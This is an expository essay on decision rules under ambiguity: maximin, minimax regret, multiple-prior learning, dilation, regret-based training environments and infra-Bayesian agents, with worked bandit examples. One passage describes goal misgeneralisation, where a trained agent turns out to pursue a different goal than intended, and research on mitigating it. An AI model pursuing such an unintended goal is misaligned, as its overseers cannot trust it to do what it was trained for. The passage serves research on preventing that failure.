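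Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, studied minimax regret as the criterion for choosing treatments from a randomised experiment, and found that a planner who uses maximin to test an innovation ignores the sample. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, generalise this finding to settings where even unlimited data may not reveal the better policy. Always keeping the status quo is a maximin rule if the status quo's worst results can occur when the new policy is no better. No rule can beat the status quo in that case, so no rule can guarantee more than the status quo's worst result, which keeping the status quo does guarantee.

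If the results of both policies are unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically doesn't even favour the status quo, because every rule then has the same worst-case value and the criterion can't rank them.

Minimax regret does provide guidance in that situation. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, calculated the exact rules and found that in many cases they come close to the greedy rule of picking the treatment with the higher success rate in the sample, though they can differ a good deal in small samples. When the two treatment groups are equal in size and each patient is either cured or not, the minimax regret rule is the greedy rule, with a coin toss to break ties.

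Stoye (2007), *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, gives formulas that show how much data can reduce worst-case regret. Regret is measured against the better of two treatments, and each cure rate may be anything from 0 to 1. With no data, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5. Data from one patient, assigned to a treatment at random, reduce it to 0.125, and data from 100 patients reduce it to about 0.017.

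The same paper describes a realistic case that supports Parmigiani. If half the population can never appear in the sample, perhaps because only some people volunteer for trials, the worst-case regret is 0.25 after one patient and stays there however many more the planner observes. When any share of the population is missing, further observations have no value beyond some finite sample size. If the planner doesn't know the share and cannot rule out that nearly everyone is missing, even minimax regret leads to a rule that ignores the data.

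Montiel Olea and colleagues conclude that in realistic problems, ignoring evidence is a bigger concern for maximin than for minimax regret. The comparison of guarantees in the two-armed problem supports this, but the missing-data case shows that minimax regret values evidence only when it helps in the worst case.

### The costs of using regret

Adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the others. Suppose the agent must pull one arm once, without randomising its choice, and p is either 0.8 or 0.1. The new arm in the last row has a mean of 1 if p is 0.8 and 0 if p is 0.1.

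| Arm | Mean if p = 0.8 | Mean if p = 0.1 | Largest regret without the new arm | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known arm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Unknown arm | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| New arm | 1 | 0 | | 0.5 |

The agent prefers the known arm at first. Once the new arm is available, it switches to the unknown arm, although it never pulls the new one. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection, and Savage compared the agent to a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken on seeing that the butcher has geese. Savage showed that the same thing can happen when the agent may choose at random. He added that such a switch would not be strange in a committee, since a new option can shift a compromise. But he accepted that the criterion cannot be said to identify the best act, and defended it only as a rule of thumb.

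Maximin's ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. It is hard to keep this advantage while fixing maximin's main fault, because both come from ignoring what the agent could have achieved.

Regret also depends on the benchmark, and changing the benchmark can reverse the advice. An agent that never explores has zero regret when compared with always pulling the known arm, or with the worst-case value used for robust bandits. The case for the trial rule depends on p being fixed and on the benchmark being an agent that knows p.

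Like maximin, minimax regret ignores how likely each state is. Savage's example was an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to take the bet, although Savage expected his readers to see the opposite bet as a very sound investment.

The criterion can distort estimates for the same reason. Suppose an agent sees 100 tosses of a biased coin and must estimate the probability of heads, and its regret is its squared error. The minimax-regret rule moves the observed frequency one eleventh of the way towards 1/2, so 80 heads give an estimate of 0.77. If the true probability is 1/2, the observed frequency has an expected squared error 21% higher than the minimax-regret estimate. But its expected error is lower whenever the true probability is below 0.29 or above 0.71.

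Minimising worst-case regret may also fail to single out one rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the data leave enough doubt about which policy is better, infinitely many rules can minimise the largest regret. In one of their examples, a country considers a policy that other countries have tried. The estimated effect in the most similar country has a standard error of 3.9, and the true effect at home may differ from the true effect there by up to 18.75. If the estimate is 19, one optimal rule gives the policy to everyone and another gives it to about 91% of the population. To choose among the optimal rules, they suggest using the one that randomises least often.

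For a learning agent, the most serious drawback of minimising worst-case regret is that a missed opportunity counts in the same way as a disaster. Suppose a familiar action gives 0.4 per round for 100 rounds. An untried action gives either 0.9 per round or nothing, and an agent that tries it can never go back. Never trying it risks a regret of 50, while trying it risks 40. An agent that minimises worst-case regret and cannot randomise its choice therefore tries it, even if almost all its evidence suggests that the action gives nothing. A maximin agent would keep to the familiar action.

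A large enough penalty for the disaster would change the decision, but then the agent's safety depends on whether its designer set the penalty high enough. The agent's choice in the ladder example is also sensitive to the values assigned to outcomes. If a sound ladder is worth 20 instead of 1, and there is no test, the minimax-regret agent uses the ladder with probability 70% instead of 18%, even though the injury is just as bad.

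Giocoli reports that by 1961 Savage had given up on the minimax theory and called it "an acknowledged failure". By then he preferred Bayesian methods.

### Building training environments by regret

Reinforcement learning researchers also use minimax regret to choose training environments. Developers often train an agent in simulated environments, called *levels*, and want it to cope with levels it has never seen. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) compared three ways to generate levels for an agent that must find a goal in a grid of obstacles while seeing only its immediate surroundings.

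One method places the obstacles at random, which rarely produces a maze. Another follows maximin and trains an adversary to minimise the agent's score. The adversary can do this most easily by walling off the goal. Every policy scores zero on such a level, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

PAIRED adds a second agent that works with the adversary. The adversary's reward is the second agent's best score on a level minus the first agent's average score, which estimates the first agent's regret. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible level because both agents fail. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level that the second agent can solve and the first cannot. As the first agent improves, the adversary has to make the levels harder.

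Dennis and colleagues prove that if the two sides reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the second agent jointly play their best response, the first agent's policy minimises its worst-case regret. They also prove that when success and failure are clearly separated and some policy succeeds on every solvable level, minimax regret selects such a policy. Training may not reach an equilibrium, so these results may not hold for a trained agent.

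On two hand-made mazes, agents trained with PAIRED solved 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against the score-lowering adversary solved 10% and 0%, and those trained on random levels solved neither maze. Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten trials per run, but the advantage also appeared in a simulated hopping robot. Once the score-lowering adversary could apply its full force to the robot's joints, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

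Regret has since proved difficult to measure, because nobody knows the optimal score on a complex level. *TRACED* (2025) describes a common substitute, *positive value loss*, which averages how far outcomes exceed the agent's predictions during an episode. This measures surprise as much as regret, so an agent that fails a solvable level just as it expected would score almost zero. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Their new estimate and level generator together consistently outperformed earlier methods, by a wider margin in larger environments.

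Others have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by *learnability*, which is higher for levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. Learnability can be calculated without estimating the optimal score, but it is zero for a solvable level that the agent always fails, where the regret is greatest.

Regret-based training may also help with *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent performs well in training but turns out to pursue a different goal elsewhere. For example, if the exit is nearly always in the same corner during training, the agent may learn to go to that corner rather than to the exit. The few levels with the exit elsewhere hardly affect its average score, but its regret on them is high, so an adversary trained to maximise regret will generate more of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization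 via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on levels chosen by estimated regret were more robust to this failure than agents trained on random levels.

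## Ambiguity that remains after learning

A maximin agent's caution would do little lasting harm if experience removed the ambiguity that causes it. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when experience does this for an agent whose actions don't affect the data it sees. When an agent chooses its own data, its caution may also keep it from making the observations that would remove the ambiguity.

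### Repeated draws from one urn

Massimo Marinacci showed in 2002 that ambiguity fades when an agent keeps drawing from the same urn and putting the ball back. *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) restates this result and extends it to agents whose hypotheses are all false. In the paper's example, an urn holds three balls, each red or white, and the agent believes that either one or two of them are white. One of its priors gives two white balls a probability of 1/2, so the first ball drawn is white with probability 0.50. Another gives two white balls a probability of 3/4, which raises the probability that the first ball is white to 0.58. The agent updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule, and each white ball drawn doubles the odds that the urn holds two white balls, while each red ball halves them. After 20 white and 10 red draws, the two predictions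 differ by only about 0.0002.

Marinacci's result requires every prior to give the true composition a positive probability, but the extension requires only that the data clearly favour one hypothesis, even a false one. If the draws are white 60% of the time, both priors converge on the two-white urn, so the agent ends up with no ambiguity and a slightly wrong belief. If white and red are equally likely, the evidence keeps returning to a tie, and at every tie the agent's beliefs disagree as much as they did at the start.

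Exact ties of this kind are rare in theory, but Marinacci and Massari are reluctant to conclude that ambiguity usually fades in practice. They point to stock returns, where large amounts of data have not singled out one model.

Ambiguity also persists about anything the agent never sees. In another of their examples, two hypotheses about an urn with three colours agree on the first colour and disagree on the other two, and only the first colour ever appears. An untried bandit arm is similar, except that the agent's own choices cause the gap in the data.

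Experiments disagree about whether people become less averse to ambiguity as they learn. Ellsberg's pattern violates the *sure-thing principle*, which says that a choice between two bets should not depend on cases where both pay the same. *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* found that such violations did not decrease as people learned from samples. Ambiguity may not have been the cause, since prospect theory allows these violations even when people know the probabilities. Zimper and Ma (2017) keep ambiguity as the explanation in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*. Their agent retains every prior that fits nearly as well as the best one, and a "stubbornness" parameter sets how much ambiguity remains in the limit.

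### Urns that change between draws

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, compare three urns, each with five balls that are black or white. In each urn, the toss of a fair coin decided the colour of one ball, the coin ball. The urns differ in the other four:

- The known urn has two black and two white.
- The fixed urn has at least one of each colour, and the agent knows nothing about the remaining two.
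- The changing urn follows the same rule, but a new administrator, who knows nothing of earlier draws, replaces the four balls before every draw. The coin ball keeps its colour.

The table gives the lowest probability, consistent with the agent's beliefs, that the next draw is black. A maximin agent would pay up to this amount for a bet that returns 1 on black.

| Urn | Before any draw | After one black ball | After many draws, 60% black |
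|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Fixed | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Changing | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The agent eventually treats the fixed urn like the known one. With the changing urn, it learns that the coin ball is black, but the next administrator may put in only one other black ball. That would make the probability of black 2/5, so the agent values a bet on black at only 0.4. The next administrator may also put in three other black balls, so the agent values a bet on white at only 0.2. However many balls it sees, it will pay no more than 0.6 in total for the two bets bought separately, although one of them must return 1.

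In Epstein and Schneider's model, the agent has a set of priors over a fixed feature θ, here the colour of the coin ball. It also has a set of *likelihoods*, each of which gives the probability of every observation for each value of θ. Any likelihood in the set may apply to any draw. A *theory* consists of one prior and one likelihood for each past draw. The agent keeps a theory only if

probability of the data under the theory ≥ α × probability of the data under the best theory,

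where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. It updates the theories that pass this test by Bayes' rule. For the next draw, it combines the resulting beliefs about θ with every likelihood in the set, because it does not expect to learn which one will apply.

Suppose three of the first five balls from the changing urn are black. According to one theory, the administrators put in three black balls every time. If so, the coin ball is more likely to be white than black. The data are 17% as probable under this theory as under the best one, so an agent with α = 0.1 keeps it. If six of the first ten balls are black, the ratio falls to 3%, and the agent drops the theory. The agent repeats the test after every draw, so a rejected theory can return. Without the test, it would keep every theory and might never learn the colour of the coin ball.

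Data can also create ambiguity. The agent starts with a single probability of 1/2 that the coin ball is black. After one black draw, this probability is 2/3 if one of the other four balls is black and 4/7 if three are, so the agent now has a range of probabilities.

Epstein and Schneider prove that the agent becomes certain of one value of θ if the observed frequencies converge, that value fits them best, and every prior gives it either no weight or at least some minimum weight. The next draw remains ambiguous even then. An agent in a robust bandit is in much the same position, since it can learn which set the outcomes come from but not which member the adversary will pick next.

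The modeller decides in advance what the agent will try to learn. If the administrators put in the same balls every time, the agent would still value black at 0.4 when its true probability was 0.6, and it could never learn from observation that its caution was needless. Epstein and Schneider defend this caution by arguing that no finite sample can distinguish a constant process from many that keep changing.

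### When every observation widens the range

Suppose two coins lie covered on a table. One is fair, and the other's bias is completely unknown. A ticket pays 1 if the coins match. If the second coin lands heads with probability q, the chance of a match is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. Uncovering the fair coin changes this chance to q if it shows heads or 1 − q if it shows tails. Because q is unknown, the chance of a match could now be anything from 0 to 1 in either case.

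Statisticians call this *dilation*, meaning that every possible observation widens the range of probabilities. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, review the subject, including their 1993 work on which sets of probabilities are prone to it. They note that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997), in *Divisive conditioning*, show that in some models dilation appears even in the limit of unlimited data.

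Dilation can cost a maximin agent money. Before it sees the fair coin, the agent values the ticket at 0.5 and will pay 0.49 for it. Afterwards it values the ticket at 0 and will sell it for 0.01, so it loses 0.48 whichever way the coin landed. An agent that foresees this would pay not to look. This is an example of *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent abandons a plan it preferred at the start, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

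### Ways to stay consistent

The agent could ignore the observation. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, give the example of a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. The doctor knows how common each disease is overall but not how either relates to the address.

If a third of such patients have tuberculosis and every wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1, always diagnosing flu has an expected loss of 1/3. A doctor who takes the address into account and assumes the worst has to allow for any probability of tuberculosis in that neighbourhood. Tossing a coin between the two diagnoses then minimises the worst-case expected loss, which is 1/2.

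Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the address gives the best worst-case result of any rule, because address and disease might be unrelated, and in that case no rule can do better than 1/3. The proof assumes that the doctor knows nothing about how address and disease are related and that the harm from a mistake does not depend on the address. If either assumption fails, the best rule may use the address.

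The same argument applies however many past patients the doctor has seen, so a doctor who follows this criterion ignores the records forever. Savage found the same fault in maximin. Grünwald and Halpern recommend ignoring information only "for a while". They compare a doctor who ignores the address with a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior and has seen four patients. In this version, the diseases are equally common and one kind of mistake is 1.4 times as bad as the other. If the address is irrelevant, the Bayesian's expected loss is 14% higher than that of the doctor who ignores it. If the address fully determines the disease, the Bayesian diagnoses correctly and the other doctor is wrong half the time.

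Epstein and Schneider avoid inconsistency by building the agent's plans backwards, one step at a time:

value now = reward now + β × worst-case expected value at the next step,

where β is the discount factor. The agent takes the worst case separately at each step, so its later choices agree with its plan. With the two coins, the ticket is worth 0 after either result, so it is worth 0 beforehand too, and the agent never buys it. This consistency comes at the price of more pessimism, because the worst case now allows the second coin's bias to depend on how the first one landed. Nor does it make the agent willing to look. If someone uncovered both coins at once, the agent could still value the ticket at 0.5, so it would pay to avoid seeing the fair coin first.

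Infra-Bayesian agents use a different update, which keeps track of what the agent would have received had events gone otherwise.

### Bandits with several priors

In the standard theory of bandits with discounted rewards, each arm has a *Gittins index*, the certain reward per round that the agent would accept in place of the arm, given that it could stop pulling the arm at any time. When the arms are independent, the best policy is to pull the arm with the highest index in every round. Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, proves that this still holds for a maximin agent with a set of priors, if the index takes the worst case into account. More ambiguity about an arm reduces the agent's incentive to experiment with it, while more ambiguity about the other arms increases that incentive.

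How much ambiguity discourages experimentation depends on the priors in the set. The maximin agent in the two-armed problem considers every value of p from 0.1 to 0.9 on its own, which amounts to having one prior that is certain of 0.1. Suppose instead that every prior gives p = 0.9 a probability between 10% and 50%, and p = 0.1 the rest. The trial rule earns 89.9 in the good case and 46.0 in the bad one, so its worst-case expected total is

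0.1 × 89.9 + 0.9 × 46.0 = 50.4.

This is more than the 50 that the known arm guarantees, so the agent explores. A worst-case agent can still experiment if even its most pessimistic prior gives a reasonable chance of good news.

In *Optimal Learning Under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, Epstein and Ji study a related problem in which the agent can postpone a single choice while paying to observe a signal. Their agent is also ambiguity-averse, but it carries out the plan it makes at the start.

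Anderson (2012) tested in the laboratory whether ambiguity aversion explains why people experiment too little. An ambiguity-averse person should have a low Gittins index for an uncertain arm, because experimenting means accepting the uncertainty. But that person should also pay more than an ambiguity-neutral person to learn the arm's true mean, because knowing it removes the uncertainty. Someone who merely undervalues information would pay less. Anderson measured both the index and the payment for each of six two-armed bandits. The indexes were significantly lower than optimal and the payments significantly higher, as ambiguity aversion predicts.

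The second prediction does not hold for every worst-case agent. Suppose an agent has one pull, p is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent's priors give 0.9 a probability between 30% and 70%. If the known arm yields 0.2, learning p before the pull is worth 0.07 to a maximin agent and 0.05 to a neutral agent that considers the two values equally likely. If the known arm yields 0.5, learning p is worth 0.12 to the maximin agent and 0.20 to the neutral one.

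Anderson also defines ambiguity aversion broadly, as a dislike of uncertainty about an arm's average quality. A demonstration on the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application* page draws the arms' means from beta distributions. Someone who knew those distributions would face no ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense, so the results may partly reflect a dislike of multi-stage uncertainty.

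### Familiar choices that nothing contradicts

Economists call the long-run result of too little experimentation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything the action lets it observe. Its beliefs about other actions may be badly wrong. The pessimist that never tries the unknown arm is in such an equilibrium.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) prove in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* that when agents observe their own rewards, more ambiguity aversion makes more choices self-confirming. Suppose an agent has pulled one arm for years and knows that it pays 0.5 on average. It has never tried the other arm, whose expected reward, averaged over the agent's beliefs, is 0.6. An ambiguity-neutral agent switches. Greater aversion lowers the value of the untried arm but not that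 of the familiar one, whose average reward is no longer in doubt. With enough aversion the agent stays, even if the other arm really pays 0.9. An agent that stays with an inferior familiar arm when neutral will also stay when averse.

The theorem shows that ambiguity aversion can sustain inferior habits, but not how often agents acquire them. It also leaves out the value of information for later rounds, which could lead a patient agent to experiment.

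### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

In these models, the agent's attitude to ambiguity stays the same even when its beliefs change. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the agent's caution depend on its experience. The agent has a set of models and a prior over them, but worries that all of them are wrong. For each model q, it calculates

lowest value, over all distributions p, of [expected reward under p + KL divergence of p from q / λ],

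and averages the results over its beliefs about the models. When λ is near 0, only distributions very close to q matter, and the agent simply maximises expected reward. When λ is large, it considers almost any distribution that the model doesn't rule out.

Caution follows from how badly the models have fitted the data:

λ = ln(probability of the data under the best unrestricted alternative / probability under the agent's best model) / (c × t),

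where t is the number of rounds so far and c is a positive constant.

In one of Lanzani's examples, an agent sees a coin toss in every round. It can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and it wins or loses 1 if it bets. Its two models give heads a probability of 0.9 and 0.4, but the true probability is 0.6. The 0.4 model fits the data better, so an agent that maximises expected reward eventually bets on tails and loses 0.2 per round on average. With Lanzani's rule, λ settles at about 0.081/c, which is high enough to make the agent stay out if c is below 0.2. The agent then stops losing money but never discovers that betting on heads would earn 0.2 per round on average.

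Lanzani proves that, for a suitable c that depends on the problem, this rule comes as close as desired to two goals. The agent earns at least what it could guarantee against every possible outcome, and it does nearly as well as possible if one of its models is nearly right. Rules that react much more strongly or weakly to a poor fit fail at least one of these goals in some problems. If all of the agent's models are wrong and its behaviour settles down, reacting too strongly leads it to follow maximin, while reacting too weakly leads it to trust the best-fitting model, however poor.

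The proof does not cover bandits, because models that fit one arm equally well may disagree about another. But the rule still changes how a cautious agent treats an unfamiliar arm. Suppose the known arm always pays exactly 0.5, and the agent's only model gives the unknown arm a 60% chance of paying 1. The agent prefers the unknown arm when λ is below about 0.81. If earlier surprises have raised the logarithm in the formula to 10, and c is 0.1, then λ is 1 after 100 rounds and the agent stays with the known arm. As long as that arm pays as expected, the logarithm stays at 10 while t grows, so λ falls below 0.81 after 124 rounds and the agent tries the unknown arm. If the results fit the model badly, λ rises and the agent may return to the known arm until λ falls again.

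Lanzani uses a similar cycle to explain changes in monetary policy. A central bank's models fit well under a conservative policy, so the bank becomes less cautious and tries an aggressive one. The models fail to predict that the aggressive policy makes inflation more variable, and their poor fit leads the bank to return to the conservative policy. When c is small enough, neither policy is stable.

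This kind of exploration is a side effect of fading caution, since the agent is not trying to learn anything. If its model gave the unknown arm a 40% chance of success instead of 60%, even an agent with λ at 0 would never try it.

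## How a prior over sets of distributions makes infra-Bayesian agents explore

A maximin agent stops learning because it takes the worst case over everything it doesn't know, including whatever an experiment might reveal. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of agents that take the worst case only within each hypothesis. These agents average between hypotheses using an ordinary prior, which can make experiments worthwhile.

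### Hypotheses that leave most of the world open

Kosoy and Appel were mainly worried about realizability, not exploration. An agent in the real world can hardly ever satisfy realizability, because the world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex, so no hypothesis that the agent can compute describes all of it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they assign probability 1 to a set of hypotheses that are all simple enough to compute.

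Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of the damage this can do. An agent watches a coin and assumes that the tosses are independent, with an unknown bias. But the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, and that side does not appear in the next run. The agent needs about a third of the next run to get back to even odds, so it would bet on the wrong side about a third of the time, however long it watches.

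A credal set lets a hypothesis describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others follow no pattern the agent could compute. The set of all distributions in which every second bit is certain to be 0 captures this regularity exactly. Any single distribution, including an average over the whole set, would also make predictions about the other bits, and those could be badly wrong.

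An agent can protect itself from a better predictor by leaving some things unspecified and assuming the worst about them. In another of Gelb's examples, an agent called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, each with a 1/2 probability that the answer is "yes". The learner can decline to bet, or bet on the answer and win 1.10 or lose 1. A Bayesian learner who thinks that Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers expects to gain 0.05 and accepts. But Omega can predict both the answers and the bets, so it asks a question that the learner will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three-quarters of the time. The Bayesian learner therefore loses an average of 0.475 per bet. A learner whose credal set includes every way in which Omega might choose finds that betting has a negative worst-case value, and declines.

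### Laws and the prior over them

The hypotheses of an infra-Bayesian agent are called *laws*. A law assigns to each policy a credal set of probability distributions over complete histories of actions and observations. An ordinary environment assigns just one distribution to each policy, so a law amounts to a set of environments that the agent does not try to tell apart. The agent has a prior over laws and picks the policy with the highest value, where

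value of a policy = sum over laws of (prior weight of the law × lowest expected reward that the law allows under the policy).

This is the usual Bayesian expected reward if each law allows only one distribution per policy, and maximin if there is only one law.

The two-armed problem illustrates the difference. The known arm gives 0.5 on average, and there are 100 rounds. Suppose the agent has two laws, each with a prior weight of 1/2. Under the *high law*, an adversary sets the unknown arm's success probability anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 in each round. Under the *low law*, the adversary's range is 0.1 to 0.3. The last column of the table is for an agent that instead has a single *wide law* with a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

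| Policy | Worst case, high law | Worst case, low law | Average | Worst case, wide law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the unknown arm | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always pull the unknown arm | 70 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Ten pulls, then certain knowledge of the law | 70 | 46 | 58 | not possible |
| Trial rule (ten pulls, keep after six successes) | 67.3 | 45.4 | 56.3 | about 15 |
| Trial with continued checking | 68.0 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |

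If ten pulls revealed the law with certainty, the agent would get 0.7 per round under the high law. Under the low law, it would get 0.1 per round for ten rounds and 0.5 for the other 90. The average total is 58, so the agent prefers this trial to the known arm, which yields 50. Under the real trial rule, the agent sometimes draws the wrong conclusion, and the adversary exploits this under the low law by raising the success probability to 0.3 whenever a few more successes might mislead the agent into keeping the arm. The rule still averages 56.3.

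Under the wide law alone, the agent never explores, just like the maximin agent. The trial rule does especially badly because the adversary can let the arm succeed until the agent commits to it and then let it fail.

Limiting the adversary to the two narrower ranges would not restore exploration unless the agent also averaged over them. If the adversary could choose the high law or the low law at the start but then had to keep to it, the trial rule would guarantee only 45.4, the lower of its two values. Compared with the known arm, the trial rule gains 17.3 under the high law and loses 4.6 under the low law, but an agent that considers only the worse case ignores the gain. An infra-Bayesian agent values information because it averages across the laws. With these two laws, the trial rule beats the known arm when the high law's prior weight is above about 21%.

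Within a law, the agent remains as cautious as any maximin agent. Even if the unknown arm succeeds 90% of the time for years, an agent that is sure of the high law still counts on only a 70% chance of success in the next round.

In the trial with continued checking (last row), the agent keeps the unknown arm after ten pulls only while at least half of all the arm's pulls have succeeded. If an adversary lets the arm succeed at first and then makes it fail, the agent leaves instead of staying for all 90 remaining rounds. When the agent adds the wide law to the other two and gives each a weight of 1/3, the original trial rule averages about 43 and does worse than the known arm, but the trial with checking averages 53.3. The agent can therefore find an unknown arm worth trying even when it gives weight to the possibility that the arm's past reveals nothing about its future.

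### Keeping track of what might have happened

An agent could choose its policy at the start and follow it. If it instead updates its beliefs as it goes, it needs an update rule that leads to the same choices. Updating every distribution in a credal set separately does not lead to the same choices. The agent that bought the ticket on two coins for 0.49 and then sold it for 0.01 updated its beliefs this way.

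Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, implement the rule that Kosoy and Appel use instead. The agent attaches two numbers to each distribution, a *scale* that starts at 1 and an *offset* that starts at 0. After an observation,

new scale = old scale × probability of the observation,

new offset = old offset + old scale × expected reward from the branches that the observation ruled out.

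The expected reward in the second line counts each ruled-out branch in proportion to its probability. The agent then picks the policy with the highest worst case of

scale × expected reward given the observation + offset.

(A final rescaling puts the numbers back on a standard range without changing the agent's choices.)

The ticket pays 1 if the two coins match, and q is the second coin's unknown chance of heads. Suppose the fair coin shows heads, and the agent would have kept the ticket if it had shown tails. The scale is now 1/2, and the offset is ½(1 − q), the value of the tails branch. Keeping the ticket is worth ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for every q. Selling it for 0.01 is worth 0.005 + ½(1 − q), which could be as low as 0.005, so the agent keeps the ticket, as it had planned. The offset accounts for how a low q lowers the ticket's value after heads but would have raised it after tails.

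This consistency makes updating more complicated. Unlike Bayes' rule, the right update depends on the agent's reward function and on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently, as Kosoy noted in the AXRP interview.

The agent also uses the scales to learn which law holds. If the unknown arm fails ten times in a row, every distribution under the high law gives this a probability of at most 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, while every distribution under the low law gives it at least 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The high law then has almost no influence on the agent's choices. When each law allows only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. In this case, Aryal and colleagues' agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in tests on four ordinary bandits.

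### What the agent can learn

For an infra-Bayesian agent, a policy's regret under a law is the highest worst-case value any policy could secure under that law, minus the policy's own worst-case value. The first term, the benchmark, is 70 under the high law and 50 under the low law. Never trying the unknown arm has a regret of 20 under the high law and 0 under the low law, for an average of 10. The trial with checking has regrets of 2 and 4, respectively, for an average of 3. The benchmarks don't depend on what the agent does, so the policy with the highest prior-weighted value also has the lowest prior-weighted regret.

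A class of laws is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret goes to zero under every law in the class as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient. Total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (Gelb, 2025) proves that if a countable class of laws is learnable and the prior gives every law in it a positive weight, then an agent that maximises its prior-weighted value learns the class.

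The proof compares the agent with the family of policies that makes the class learnable. That family's regret goes to zero under each law, and so does its average regret under the prior, because a finite number of laws have almost all of the prior weight and regret never exceeds 1. The agent's average regret is no larger, so it also goes to zero. The agent's regret must then go to zero under each law with positive weight, because if it stayed above r under a law with weight w, the average would stay above w × r. For example, an agent with an average regret of 0.0001 can have a regret of at most 0.01 under a law with a weight of 1%. Laws with tiny weights can therefore take a very long time to learn. The theorem gives no rate, but Appel and Kosoy derive regret bounds for a broad class of such problems in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

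Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, shows that any countable class of laws for robust bandits is learnable. The agent plays whichever arm has the best average reward so far and tries the others more and more rarely, but never stops trying them. An adversary can make an inferior arm look good only by giving it high rewards. To keep the agent on that arm, the adversary has to keep its average reward at least as high as that of the arm the agent should have chosen, so the agent loses nothing in the long run.

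Matolcsi also reports Kosoy's more general result that a class of laws with a finite number of hidden states is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. This condition excludes traps such as Hutter's. Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of traps, because every ordinary environment, including those with traps, is also a law.

Learnability doesn't always require exploration. If the wide law is the only law in the class, an agent that never leaves the known arm has no regret, so it already meets the definition of learning. The theorem guarantees exploration only if the class contains laws under which an agent does better by exploring.

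### The objection that the agent is too pessimistic

Worst cases can be arbitrarily far from typical ones. One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work pointed out that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, yet he doesn't choose his policies based on how well they would do in that case.

Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't either, because one of its laws can cap the probability of a stroke. The agent would learn this law and plan accordingly. Under the theory, the agent assumes the worst only about what Kosoy calls "not only unknown but unknowable". A law under which the agent is doomed whatever it does doesn't affect its choices, because it adds the same amount to the value of every policy.

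The reply is convincing for an agent with a rich enough set of laws. But "unknowable" has to mean whatever the agent's laws leave undetermined, which depends on the designer, as it did for Epstein and Schneider's agent. An agent with only the wide law treats the unknown arm's success rate as unknowable even if the rate never changes and a few hundred pulls would reveal it.

Matolcsi raises a different problem, about agents that do better than their worst case. Suppose an agent has learned that touching a hot stove reduces its reward by 1 each time, and its laws allow the reward from the rest of the world to be as low as 0 per round. Suppose also that the weather turns out to be good, which gives the agent a reward of 2 per round. A policy that touches the stove only after such a windfall has no regret under these laws. An adversary minimising the agent's reward would never give it 2 to make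 it lose 1, so the policy's worst case is as good as any other policy's. Low regret therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will use what it has learned when events go better than the worst case its laws allow.

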